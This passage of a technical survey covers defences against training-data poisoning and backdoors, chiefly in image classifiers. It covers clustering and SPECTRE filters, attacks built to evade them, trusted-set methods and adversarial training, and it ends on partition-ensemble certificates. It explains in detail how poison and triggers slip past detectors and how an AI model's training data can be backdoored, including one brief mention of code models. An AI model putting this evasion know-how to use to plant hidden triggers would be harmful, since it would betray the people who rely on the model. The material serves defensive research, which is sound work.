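In the same month, Chen and colleagues published a method that does not need a bound on the amount of poisoned data. It also starts by training a network on the suspect data. It then takes the activations of the last hidden layer, reduces them to ten dimensions and splits each class into two groups with k-means, which clusters points around a chosen number of centres.

K-means always returns two groups, so the defender still has to check whether the split indicates poisoning. One clue is the groups' relative size, which was usually 15 to 85 when 15% of a class was poisoned. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30 to 70. Another clue is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the other. Clean classes scored 0.07 to 0.11 and poisoned ones 0.09 to 0.33, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

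The most reliable check, which also took the most computation, was to train a new model without the suspect group and have it classify that group. The new model gave at least 57% of each clean group the label it already had, but did so for at most 5% of each poisoned group. It assigned most poisoned samples to the class they had come from, so the check also reveals what the attacker relabelled.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. In the reviews, the attacker appended the word "travelerthehorse" to positive texts and relabelled them as negative. With 10% of every digit class poisoned, clustering put 99.97% of the samples in the correct group, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on raw pixels. It made no errors on the signs or the reviews. A defender can then relabel the poisoned samples and continue training. This took 14 passes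 through the repaired samples instead of 80 through the full dataset, and cut the error rate from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

All these attacks poisoned at least a tenth of the target class. A much smaller share is harder for k-means to isolate, presumably because splitting a large clean group in half can reduce the total distances more than separating out a few dozen poisoned points. Detection also depends on the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the representations of poisoned and clean images do not separate well for the single-pixel backdoor on CIFAR-10.

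### SPECTRE and the shape of the clean data

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) designed *SPECTRE* to fix the failure in the second ship example, where clean images vary more in some other direction than the poison varies in its own. They found this was common in real data. An attacker can also cause it by dividing the poisoned images into groups, giving each group a different trigger pixel and using all the pixels together at prediction time. This spreads the signature over several weak directions.

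SPECTRE estimates the average μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean data with a robust estimator, which a limited share of corrupted points cannot move far. It then "whitens" every representation h:

h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (h − μ̂)

After whitening, the clean data have roughly the same variance in every direction, so poison stands out even along a direction in which clean images hardly varied before. In the second ship example, the real ships have a standard deviation of 1 along the first coordinate and 3 along the second. Whitening divides the second coordinate by 3, so the real ships move to (±1, ±1) while the poisoned images stay at (5, 0). The main direction is now the first coordinate, and the real ships score 1 while the poisoned images score 25.

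The estimate is harder in a real network because the number of samples a robust estimator needs grows with the square of the dimension. Here each class had 5,000 clean images with representations of 4,096 numbers, so SPECTRE first projects the data onto a few main directions. It can miss the signature if it uses too few directions, and the estimate becomes unreliable if it uses too many. No fixed number worked for all attacks, so SPECTRE tries a range and keeps the number that gives the highest average outlier score.

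The score itself also differs from that of Tran and colleagues, because poison may stand out in one direction or in several:

τ = h̃ᵀ Q h̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened data with the poison included. At α = 0, the score weights every direction equally, and as α grows, the top direction increasingly dominates. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4. In one test, scoring by the top direction alone missed 118 of the 500 poisoned images, while the mixed score missed none.

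The comparison used images of trucks that had a trigger and the label "deer", added to the 5,000 real deer images in CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
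| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, one per group | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, one per group | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |

With 125 single-pixel images, the two older methods made the attack more successful because they discarded real deer images and kept the poisoned ones. Spectral signatures also failed with 250 images, although Tran and colleagues had mostly handled that number well with other triggers and classes. The clustering column somewhat understates how well Chen and colleagues' method works, because this version removed random members of the suspect cluster instead of the whole cluster. All three filters were given the number of poisoned images and removed one and a half times that many.

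Researchers still use spectral signatures despite these results. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes the method for models of program code, where every attack configuration tested succeeded in 100% of attempts, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

### Attacks that blur the separation

These detectors assume that, in the representations of a model trained on poisoned data, the target class's poisoned and clean samples form separate clusters, while every other class forms only one. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this the latent separability assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*.

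Early evidence suggested that spectral signatures can miss poisoned samples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on a class of 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned but had correct labels and no visible trigger. The test applied the filter directly to the poisoned class and let it flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, the filter found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found about half.

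Qi and colleagues give two reasons why the clusters normally separate. The network has to make the trigger's signal strong enough to override everything else in the picture, and it learns the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to the rest of its task. Their attack weakens both effects by changing only the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to a set of images but relabels only some of them. The network can then no longer fit the data with the rule "trigger means ship" and must also use the rest of the picture, which mixes the representations.

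The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker compensates at prediction time. In one version, the attacker divides a faint pattern into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each training image, then adds the whole pattern at higher strength to the test image. Varying the pieces also helps keep the poisoned images from forming a tight cluster.

The attack used 150 relabelled images, or 0.3% of CIFAR-10. Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE and a fourth detector of the same type all failed to stop it, although SPECTRE had removed nearly all the poison from six earlier attacks. The result depended heavily on the number of correctly labelled images with the trigger. Adding 150 of them cut the share of poison that SPECTRE removed from 67% to 7%, and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 9% to 69%. It also weakened the attack on an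 undefended model, where the success rate fell from 89% to 77%.

The attack still leaves traces. With 1,000 relabelled images, the detectors began to find it again, because the network inevitably learns a strong signal for a pattern that appears so often. Qi and colleagues could also still see a difference between poisoned and clean images when they drew the best boundary using full knowledge of which images were poisoned, which a defender does not have.

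### A backdoor or an ordinary feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, object to outlier detection itself. They pasted hats onto some cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without changing the labels. The trained model then tended to classify images as cats when they added a hat. Yet cats in hats are plausible training images, so a detector has no obvious reason to flag them. An attacker may not even need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make an ordinary model classify it as a tennis ball, and adding deer antlers has a similar effect on CIFAR-10 images.

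They therefore argue that distinguishing a trigger from a natural feature requires assumptions about the data or the attack. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) offers supporting evidence. It applied activation clustering to image sets with and without naturally occurring triggers and found that the sets' silhouette scores overlapped.

The argument rests on examples because nobody has a formal description of natural images from which to prove it. It rules out a detector that works without assumptions, but detectors are still useful where their assumptions hold. For example, a defender who expects small square stickers can look for them. Even partition ensembles assume that features shared by many training images are enough for good accuracy.

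Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with a certain feature when the training set contains k such images. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Another picture of a rare dog breed helps the model much more with that breed than another picture containing grass helps it with grass. For a successful backdoor, g is low with no poisoned images and high with all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. A natural feature that was equally common but stronger would make a better trigger than the attacker's.

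To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the method trains 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimates how much each training image affects the output on every other image. Poisoned images reinforce one another, so the method searches for a group of images that strongly affect each other. It then removes the highest-scoring 10% of the data, or 20% in one case. Across eight attack settings, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

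Few defenders have the compute for 100,000 training runs. The assumption also failed once, when 5% of the data was poisoned. A random half of the dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved this, but Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by examining the strength of the actual trigger, and a defender would not know the trigger. On a clean dataset, the method would presumably delete images that share a strong and useful natural feature.

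### What a trusted set adds

A trusted set gives defenders the examples of clean data they otherwise lack, provided the set really is clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) contaminated the trusted sets of five defences. One defence, which detects poisoned images by their frequency patterns, caught 99.95% of them after learning from 100 clean images, but only 3% when one of the 100 was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors from trained models cut the attack success rate to 13% with 1,000 clean images, but only to 82% when eight of them were poisoned.

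A defender whose data all come from the open web has to pick the trusted set out of the suspect data. In principle this is easier than removing all the poison, since a few hundred or a thousand clean images are enough. Zeng and colleagues used five common outlier scores to select the 100 least suspicious images from each CIFAR-10 class. The scores were based on distance from the class average (in two variants), the spectral signature, the loss early in training and each image's influence on the model. Across four attacks, every score did worse than random selection at least once. The purest selection from an attacked class was 94% clean, compared with the 90% expected from random selection. Against one backdoor attack, selection by a distance score yielded only poisoned images.

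People did not detect poisoned samples well enough either. Zeng and colleagues had 48 professional data labellers inspect sets of 1,000 images, 10% of them poisoned by one of 16 attacks. The labellers missed about 8% of the flipped labels and 11% of the samples with both a changed image and a changed label. They missed 86% of the poisoned images with correct labels, hardly better than guessing. They also flagged 9% of the clean images as poisoned.

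Zeng and colleagues propose an alternative, Meta-Sift, which looks for the split of the data that gives a model trained on one part the highest loss on the other. A model trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones, because their labels or features follow a different pattern. There are too many possible splits to test them all, so a small network learns a weight for each image from its loss, and the images with the highest weights form the trusted set. Zeng and colleagues report that these sets were 100% clean under a wide range of attacks and worked about as well in existing defences as clean images chosen at random.

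A ranking that reliably identifies a few clean images can still miss most of the poisoned ones. *SAGE* discarded the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift ranked lowest, and on average these included at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images.

SAGE's own trusted set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images by default: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. That is far too few to train a classifier, so SAGE compares images instead. It uses a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate image collection, to compute a representation for each image, and estimates the probability that image i is poisoned as

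ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · simᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · simᵢⱼ)

The sums run over the verified images. simᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between two representations, gⱼ is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and τ (here a scale, not an outlier score) controls how much more weight the closest matches get. SAGE deletes every image for which ĝ is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones. Each poisoned example then has about 49 times the weight of a clean one, so ĝ is about 0.83 and the image is removed. If the image's similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.7 instead, ĝ would be about 0.27 and the image would be kept.

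SAGE was tested against three targeted clean-label attacks, including those of Shafahi and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues, with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images each. It found at least 480 of them on average and deleted 769 to 995 images in total, at most 2% of the dataset. The attacks' success rates fell from 15–100% to 0–5%. When the victim trained a network from scratch, clean accuracy dropped from 95% to 90%, a large drop for so little lost data. The other defences in that comparison also ended at 88–91%, so the retraining may be the cause rather than the filter. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only half of the 250 poisoned images, but this still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

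Four clean-label backdoors were more resistant, with success rates falling from 90–94% to 13–46%. FLARE, a 2025 detector that combines the activations of all hidden layers, reduced these rates to 5–10%, but it discarded so much data that clean accuracy fell to 46–55%.

SAGE's results depended more on spreading the clean examples evenly across the classes than on how many there were. With two clean examples per class, the filter deleted about 200 clean images and needed two poisoned examples to find most of the poison. When the clean examples were drawn at random, it deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images and needed about five poisoned examples.

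The two poisoned examples are easy to find only if inspectors can recognise them. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a random sample must contain 200 images to include two poisoned ones on average. Inspectors who miss 86% of clean-label poison would have to look at more than 1,400 images to recognise two, and at the error rate that Zeng and colleagues measured, they would wrongly flag about 130 clean ones.

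SAGE also relies on the unknown poison resembling the known poison. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this would somewhat weaken their effect. SAGE was not tested against such an attack, or with a poisoned image among the verified clean ones.

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, rely on far more labelled examples. They compute representations with ImageBind, a pretrained model, and train ordinary classifiers on 10–50% of the data to distinguish poisoned from clean images. A support vector machine did best in tests with 176,200 images and three attacks. They suggest handling new attacks by adding detectors to an ensemble, so the defender must first obtain examples of each one.

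## Adversarial training against poisoned data

Adversarial training keeps every sample and changes what the model can learn from it, so unlike a filter, it does not have to tell poisoned samples from clean ones. It was originally designed to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them.

### The inner loop

Before each training step, an inner loop searches for the perturbation δ, within the limit ε, that most increases the loss. The limit usually bounds the change to each single pixel value, though some researchers bound the overall length of the change instead. Nobody can find the worst perturbation exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step several times:

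δ ← clip(δ + a · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and a is the step size. The sign determines only whether each pixel value increases or decreases, and the clipping keeps the total change within the limit. Suppose the limit is 8, the step size is 2 and there are five steps. If every step increases a pixel value, its total change is 2, 4, 6 and 8 after the first four steps. The fifth step would bring the total to 10, so clipping keeps it at 8.

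With five inner steps, each training step costs about six times as much computation as usual.

### Why it should help against altered training data

If an attacker changes a clean image by at most ε, the clean image lies within ε of the poisoned one, because distance is symmetric. Training on the worst case within that distance of the poisoned image therefore covers the clean image too, although the defender never sees it.

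Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, turned this into a theorem. Let x be a clean image and x̂ its poisoned version. Then

L(F(x, θ), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(F(x̂ + δ, θ), y)

because x − x̂ is one of the perturbations over which the maximum runs. Averaging over all the data shows that the ordinary loss on clean data is at most the adversarial loss on poisoned data. This holds for any classifier and any poisoning rate, since an unaltered image simply has a distance of zero.

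The theorem covers only availability attacks with small perturbations, and only when the defender's perturbation limit is at least as large as the attacker's. It assumes correct labels, so it does not apply to label flipping. Like the bound of Steinhardt and colleagues, it limits only the average loss, so it does not cover targeted attacks. It also does not cover backdoor attacks, because a test image with a trigger is not clean data.

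An upper bound must also be low to be useful. Weng, Lee and Wu found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified only 49% of adversarially perturbed test images correctly at a perturbation limit of 8. If we count errors instead of loss, a network with that score on poisoned data would be guaranteed only 49% accuracy on clean data, though such networks do far better in practice.

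### Strong and weak features

Tao and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model. Each sample has one strong feature, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and many weak features, which average +0.01 and −0.01. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features, the best classifier uses all the features and is right 92% of the time, while one that uses only the strong feature is right 84% of the time.

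An attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.02 can reverse the weak features, changing their average from +0.01 to −0.01. A classifier trained on this data learns to use these features in the wrong direction, and its accuracy on clean data falls to 50%. Adversarial training with the same limit makes the classifier ignore the weak features, because the inner loop can reverse them too, and accuracy returns to 84%.

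A feature is robust if it still predicts the class after any permitted perturbation, and non-robust otherwise. The example also shows why adversarial training lowers accuracy even without poisoning, since the model stops using weak features that were useful. In real images, the two kinds of feature are less clearly separated. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) finds that robust features themselves contain useful non-robust ones, so ordinary training on data prepared to contain only robust features often fails to make a network rely on robust features.

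### Six attacks

Tao and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Each attack changed pixel values in the training images by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, and the defender used the same limit. Four of the attacks use a network trained on clean data to compute their perturbations. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Perturbation added to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
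|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Noise from an autoencoder trained to do damage | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |
| Makes the image look like a chosen wrong class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Makes the image easier to classify correctly | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| Wrong-class pattern, the same for a whole class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
| Helpful pattern, the same for a whole class | 13.6% | 14.4% | 83.2% |
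| Random pattern, the same for a whole class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

Adversarial training on poisoned data brought accuracy back to within about 2.5 percentage points of what adversarial training achieves on clean data. The defence itself lowers accuracy by more than nine points, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining loss. Random noise of the same size hardly helped, so the network has to be trained on the worst perturbations rather than typical ones.

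The defender's limit need not match the attacker's as closely as the theorem requires. In tests that limited the overall length of the attacker's change to 0.5, the defender's best limit was between 0.25 and 0.4 for the four attacks that rely on a trained network, and about 0.1 was enough against random patterns. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) also describes such poison as fragile even when the training limit is smaller than the poison's.

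The choice of which changes to allow can matter more than their size. In one dataset, each image consists of a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, and ordinary networks learn only the digit because it is easier. Earlier researchers tried adversarial training with one limit for the whole image, but it failed. Tao and colleagues let the inner loop change the digit completely but kept the photograph fixed. The network then classified about 90% of images correctly even when the digits were random, compared with about 50% before. This method relied on knowing which half of the image to distrust, and a defender usually doesn't know that.

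### Adversarial examples as poison

The inner loop of adversarial training can also produce the poison. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a network on clean data, froze it, and used 250 PGD steps to perturb every training image so that this network misclassified it. They kept the original labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images classified only 6.25% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which is worse than guessing, compared with 94.6% for a model trained on clean data. In the same comparison, the "unlearnable" noise of Huang and colleagues, which makes images too easy to classify instead of too hard, reduced accuracy to 20%.

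This attack and adversarial training both involve training on adversarial examples, but adversarial training computes new perturbations for the current model at every step, so the model has to classify correctly everywhere within the perturbation limit. The poisoned images are fixed, so the victim model only has to fit those exact images. It reached 99.99% accuracy on the poisoned training images but only 6% on their clean originals.

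The damage comes from weak features with the wrong label. When the attacker perturbs an image of a dog until a frozen network classifies it as a cat, the image acquires faint features that help to recognise cats. The victim learns to associate them with the label "dog", and later classifies clean cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues tested this by giving each poisoned image the label that the frozen network assigned to it, and accuracy rose from 6% to 76%.

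Adversarial training restored accuracy to 83%. Six other defences, including random noise, blurring and several ways of mixing or cutting up training images, left it between 7% and 25%. However, adversarial training sacrifices more accuracy on harder data. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 48% under adversarial training on clean images.

Like the noise of Huang and colleagues, this poison has to be added to almost the whole dataset to work. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) describes this as a general assumption of such attacks. When Fowl and colleagues left 20% of CIFAR-10 clean, ordinary training reached 88.2% accuracy, about the same as training on the clean images alone. With half the images clean, it reached 92.2%. Both figures are higher than the 85% that adversarial training reaches on unpoisoned data. A defender who knows that at least a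 fifth of the data is clean may therefore do better without adversarial training.

### Poison built for adversarial training

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) described poison that makes adversarial training ineffective, even when the victim uses a different training algorithm from the one the attacker planned for. By then, many researchers believed that perturbations within the training limit could hardly harm an adversarially trained model. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this belief in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, with equal limits of 8 for attacker and defender. Their poison lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 13.3 percentage points, which is seven times the drop from earlier attacks and equal to the drop from discarding 83% of the training data.

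This is consistent with the theorem of Tao and colleagues. The loss on clean data is still at most the adversarial loss on poisoned data, but the theorem does not guarantee that training can make the adversarial loss small. Suppose a feature averages +10 in cats and −10 in dogs, and the perturbation limit is 8. On clean data the model can use this feature, because no permitted perturbation takes a typical cat below +2. If the attacker first shifts the averages to +2 for cats and −2 for dogs, the inner loop can push either class well past the other, and the feature becomes useless.

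The "entangled features" method of Wen and colleagues targets features that adversarially trained models rely on, whereas older attacks targeted the weak features that such models ignore. They report that the poison also works with higher training limits, with only part of the data poisoned, and against model architectures the attacker did not know. They also report that a hybrid attack can poison ordinary and adversarially trained models at the same time, so the defender cannot escape by switching between the two.

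### Cleaning the images with a diffusion model

A defender can also try to remove the perturbations before training. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, do this with a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to turn noise into realistic images step by step. They first drown the perturbation in random noise:

x_noisy = √α · x_poisoned + √(1 − α) · noise

A smaller α means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. It has learned what ordinary images look like, so it restores the cat but not the attacker's faint pattern. The defender does this once for each training image and can then train any number of networks on the results in the ordinary way.

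The cleaning must add enough noise to remove the perturbation, but not so much that it destroys the content of the image. Dolatabadi and colleagues proved that a larger perturbation requires more noise, so an attacker who wants the perturbation to survive has to make it more visible.

Against seven availability attacks on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 8–25% accuracy and training on the cleaned images gave 86–92%, which equalled or beat adversarial training in most cases. The gain was clearest against a 2022 attack built to withstand adversarial training, where the cleaned images gave 88%. Plain JPEG compression also raised accuracy, to 79–85% against six of the attacks and 69% against the seventh.

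The diffusion model must also be trained on data, but that data need not closely match the poisoned dataset. A model trained on small ImageNet images worked about as well on CIFAR-10 as one trained on CIFAR-10. Results were weaker on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the attack designed to withstand adversarial training still limited accuracy to 40%, compared with 80% on clean data. Dolatabadi and colleagues knew of no availability attack designed to survive diffusion, so their results do not cover adaptive attacks. The method would presumably leave a visible sticker in place, since it aims to preserve what a person can see, and it does not correct wrong labels.

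### Creating poison during training

Targeted attacks fall outside the theorem, but adversarial training can still help against them. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, changed the inner loop so that it creates poison instead of adversarial examples. For each batch of images, the training software

1. splits the batch at random into a "poison" part and a "target" part;
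2. picks a false label for the targets, namely the most common label in the poison part;
3. perturbs the poison part for a few steps so that training on it would push the model towards giving the targets that false label;
4. puts the two parts back together with their original labels and takes a normal training step.

The model thus repeatedly trains on poisoned data together with the image the poison is meant to affect, and learns to classify both correctly. The third step can use any known attack. Geiping and colleagues mostly used the gradient matching of *Witches' Brew*, cut from 250 steps to five. The defender doesn't need a trusted dataset or any knowledge of the real target.

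The experiments covered seven combinations of attack and training method, mostly targeted attacks, with 20 trials each. Where possible, the attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker prepared the poison on a model trained with the same defence. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 56–100% of attempts. With 75% of each batch in the poison part and gradient matching in the inner loop, they succeeded in 0–10%, even though most of them used techniques other than gradient matching. An attack that fails in all 20 trials may still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, so these results cannot distinguish rare successes from none.

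In one comparison that included filters, the attacker placed 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images around the target's representation, and the victim retrained only the last layer.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 min |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 min |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 7 min |
| Adversarial training, limit 8 | 5% | 77.8% | 42 min |
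| Adversarial training, limit 16 | 5% | 59.0% | 43 min |
| Created poison, 25% of each batch | 90% | 91.2% | 31 min |
| Created poison, 50% of each batch | 70% | 89.8% | 35 min |
| Created poison, 75% of each batch | 10% | 88.6% | 40 min |

Creating poison during training lowers accuracy by about three points, compared with fourteen or more for ordinary adversarial training, but takes nearly as long. The two filters did better still and had almost no downside. Geiping and colleagues point out that filters are well suited to this attack, because the poisoned images cluster around one point, and that they gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images. Their method protected much better than the filters when the victim trained a network from scratch on data poisoned by gradient matching.

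The defence also changes how the network represents poisoned images. In an undefended network, poisoned images represented close to a target cause the network to assign the target to their own class. In the defended network, the few that still come close are assigned to the target's class instead, as if they were mislabelled images.

Adversarial training against backdoor patches required a different inner loop. The attacker stamped a 4 × 4 pixel patch on 5% of the training images, and the attack succeeded 70% of the time with a noisy checkerboard and 80% with a small logo. Searching for the worst patch during training took six hours and barely helped. Pasting in random pieces of other training images took no longer than ordinary training, kept accuracy above 91% and cut both success rates to about 26%. Pasting in patches of random noise cut the checkerboard's success rate to 30% but the logo's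 only to 66%. The defence's success again depended on whether the training perturbations resembled the attacker's.

### Why a backdoor can become stronger

Standard adversarial training can make models more vulnerable to backdoor attacks. In 2020, Weng and colleagues compared it with ordinary training after adding a small sticker to the corner of 5% of the training images, all from one class and correctly labelled.

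| Dataset | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, as in the running example, the attack's success rate rose from 15% to 89% after adversarial training. Even a single-pixel trigger succeeded in 70% of attempts, up from 31%.

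An ordinary network can recognise a correctly labelled ship by its many ship-like features, so it relies little on the sticker. Adversarial training takes away the weak features but not the sticker, because a change of 8 steps out of 255 does not hide a high-contrast square. That leaves the sticker as one of the network's most reliable signs of the class. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of the paper favoured describing the finding as a difference in the features that the two kinds of network use, rather than as a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness.

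The poison was also hard to find after training. When Weng and colleagues applied spectral signatures to adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, 50%, 11% and 5% of the removed images were poisoned, at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%. Poisoned images made up 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class, so removing images from that class at random would have worked about as well. However, a method that reconstructs the trigger from a trained model and then trains the model to ignore it was more effective on adversarially trained networks. With a complex watermark as the trigger, it reduced the attack's success rate to 1%, compared with 39% for an ordinary network with mislabelled poison.

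A year later, *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reported a contrary result on handwritten digits, using an "X" as the trigger. The backdoor succeeded essentially every time after ordinary training, but in at most 5% of attempts after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's error on the training data rose steadily with the amount of poison, which suggests that it did not fit the poisoned digits and so did not learn the trigger. Weng's images are correctly labelled, so a network does not have this difficulty fitting them.

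### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that whether adversarial training makes a model more vulnerable to backdoors depends on the perturbations used in training. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still reports that experiments generally find that adversarial robustness can increase this vulnerability.

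They repeated the sticker experiment on CIFAR-10 with a range of limits. Up to a limit of 12, the backdoor became stronger as the limit rose, as Weng and colleagues had found. At 16, the backdoor's success rate dropped to nearly zero, but accuracy was down to about 70%. A plausible explanation is that the inner loop, which searches for changes that fool the network, adds a faint copy of the trigger to images of other classes. With a large enough limit, the copy is strong enough that the network learns not to rely on the trigger.

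Against a small sticker, moving pixels worked much better than changing their values. Spatial adversarial training slightly warps the image in the inner loop, which distorts the sticker. It cut the attack's success rate to about zero while keeping accuracy near 85%. Changing pixel values worked better against a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image. Limiting the changes to only 4 cut the success rate from 98% to 5%, while warping left it at about 80%. A blended picture changes every pixel a little, so small changes to every pixel can cancel it.

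A defender does not know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined warping with small pixel changes. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97% to 2%, and accuracy fell from 94% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate fell from 98% to 5%, though one attack still reached 23%, and accuracy fell from 76% to 56%. A competing method that repairs the finished model using clean data kept accuracy at 88% on CIFAR-10 and left an average success rate of 8%. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, instead train adversarially only on the data that remains after removing suspected poison.

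Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which optimised the poison against an adversarially trained model. It succeeded in less than 3% of attempts. However, the attack was weak even against ordinary training, where its success rate was at most 49%, and they suspect that the optimisation problem was too hard for their method to solve.

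## Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data

A partition ensemble limits how many models a poisoned sample can affect, whatever the sample looks like. The defender therefore doesn't have to recognise the poison, as a filter must, or guess its form, as adversarial training requires.

### From bagging to partitions

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is a standard method from the 1990s for making predictions more stable. The defender draws many random subsamples from the training set, trains a model on each and predicts by majority vote. In the classic version, each subsample is as large as the dataset and can contain the same sample more than once. Each sample therefore appears in the training data of about 63% of the models, so a single poisoned sample can affect a majority of the votes.

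One image among 50,000 will rarely change a model's vote, but nobody can prove this for an ordinary deep network. A proof that covers every kind of model has to assume that a single poisoned sample in a model's training data can change its vote. Smaller subsamples reduce the number of models trained on any given image, but they still overlap. If 250 models each train on 1,000 of the 50,000 images, each image is used in five models on average, and some are used in more than ten.

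Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, removed the overlap. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute a hash of every training sample, which is a number that a fixed rule derives from the sample. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by the number of models, k. The remainder decides which of the k parts the sample joins.
3. Sort each part in a fixed order, set the random seed and train one model on it.
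4. At prediction, let every model vote. The class with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to the class with the lower number.

The hash must depend only on the sample itself. If the defender instead assigned samples to the parts in rotation, one inserted image would shift every later image into the next part and change all the models. The sorting and the fixed seed ensure that training on the same part always gives the same model, so a model whose part is unchanged votes exactly as before.

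### From the vote gap to a certificate

Inserting or deleting one training sample changes one part, and so at most one vote. The most harmful change takes a vote from the winning class A and gives it to a rival B, which narrows the gap between them by two. After r insertions or deletions, the gap is still at least n_A − n_B − 2r, where n_A and n_B are the original vote counts. The prediction holds as long as this number is positive, or zero if the tie rule favours A. The number of changes that it is certain to survive is therefore

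ρ = ⌊(n_A − max over B ≠ A of (n_B + t_B)) / 2⌋

where t_B is 1 if B wins a tie against A and 0 if it does not.

Suppose 250 models classify a picture, with 150 voting for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 40 for other classes. Switching a vote from "cat" to "dog" narrows the 90-vote gap by two, so 45 switches produce a tie at 105 votes each. Each inserted or deleted training example can change at most one model's vote, so the prediction survives 45 insertions or deletions if ties go to "cat", and 44 if they go to "dog". The other 40 votes are less useful to the attacker because switching one of them to "dog" narrows the gap by only one.

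Replacing a sample can count as two changes because it amounts to a deletion and an insertion. The altered image usually has a different hash, so the original disappears from one part of the data while the new version appears in another, and two models change. The prediction in the example therefore survives only 22 replacements. An attacker who adds new images to the web makes one change per image, while one who perturbs images that the defender would have collected anyway makes two.

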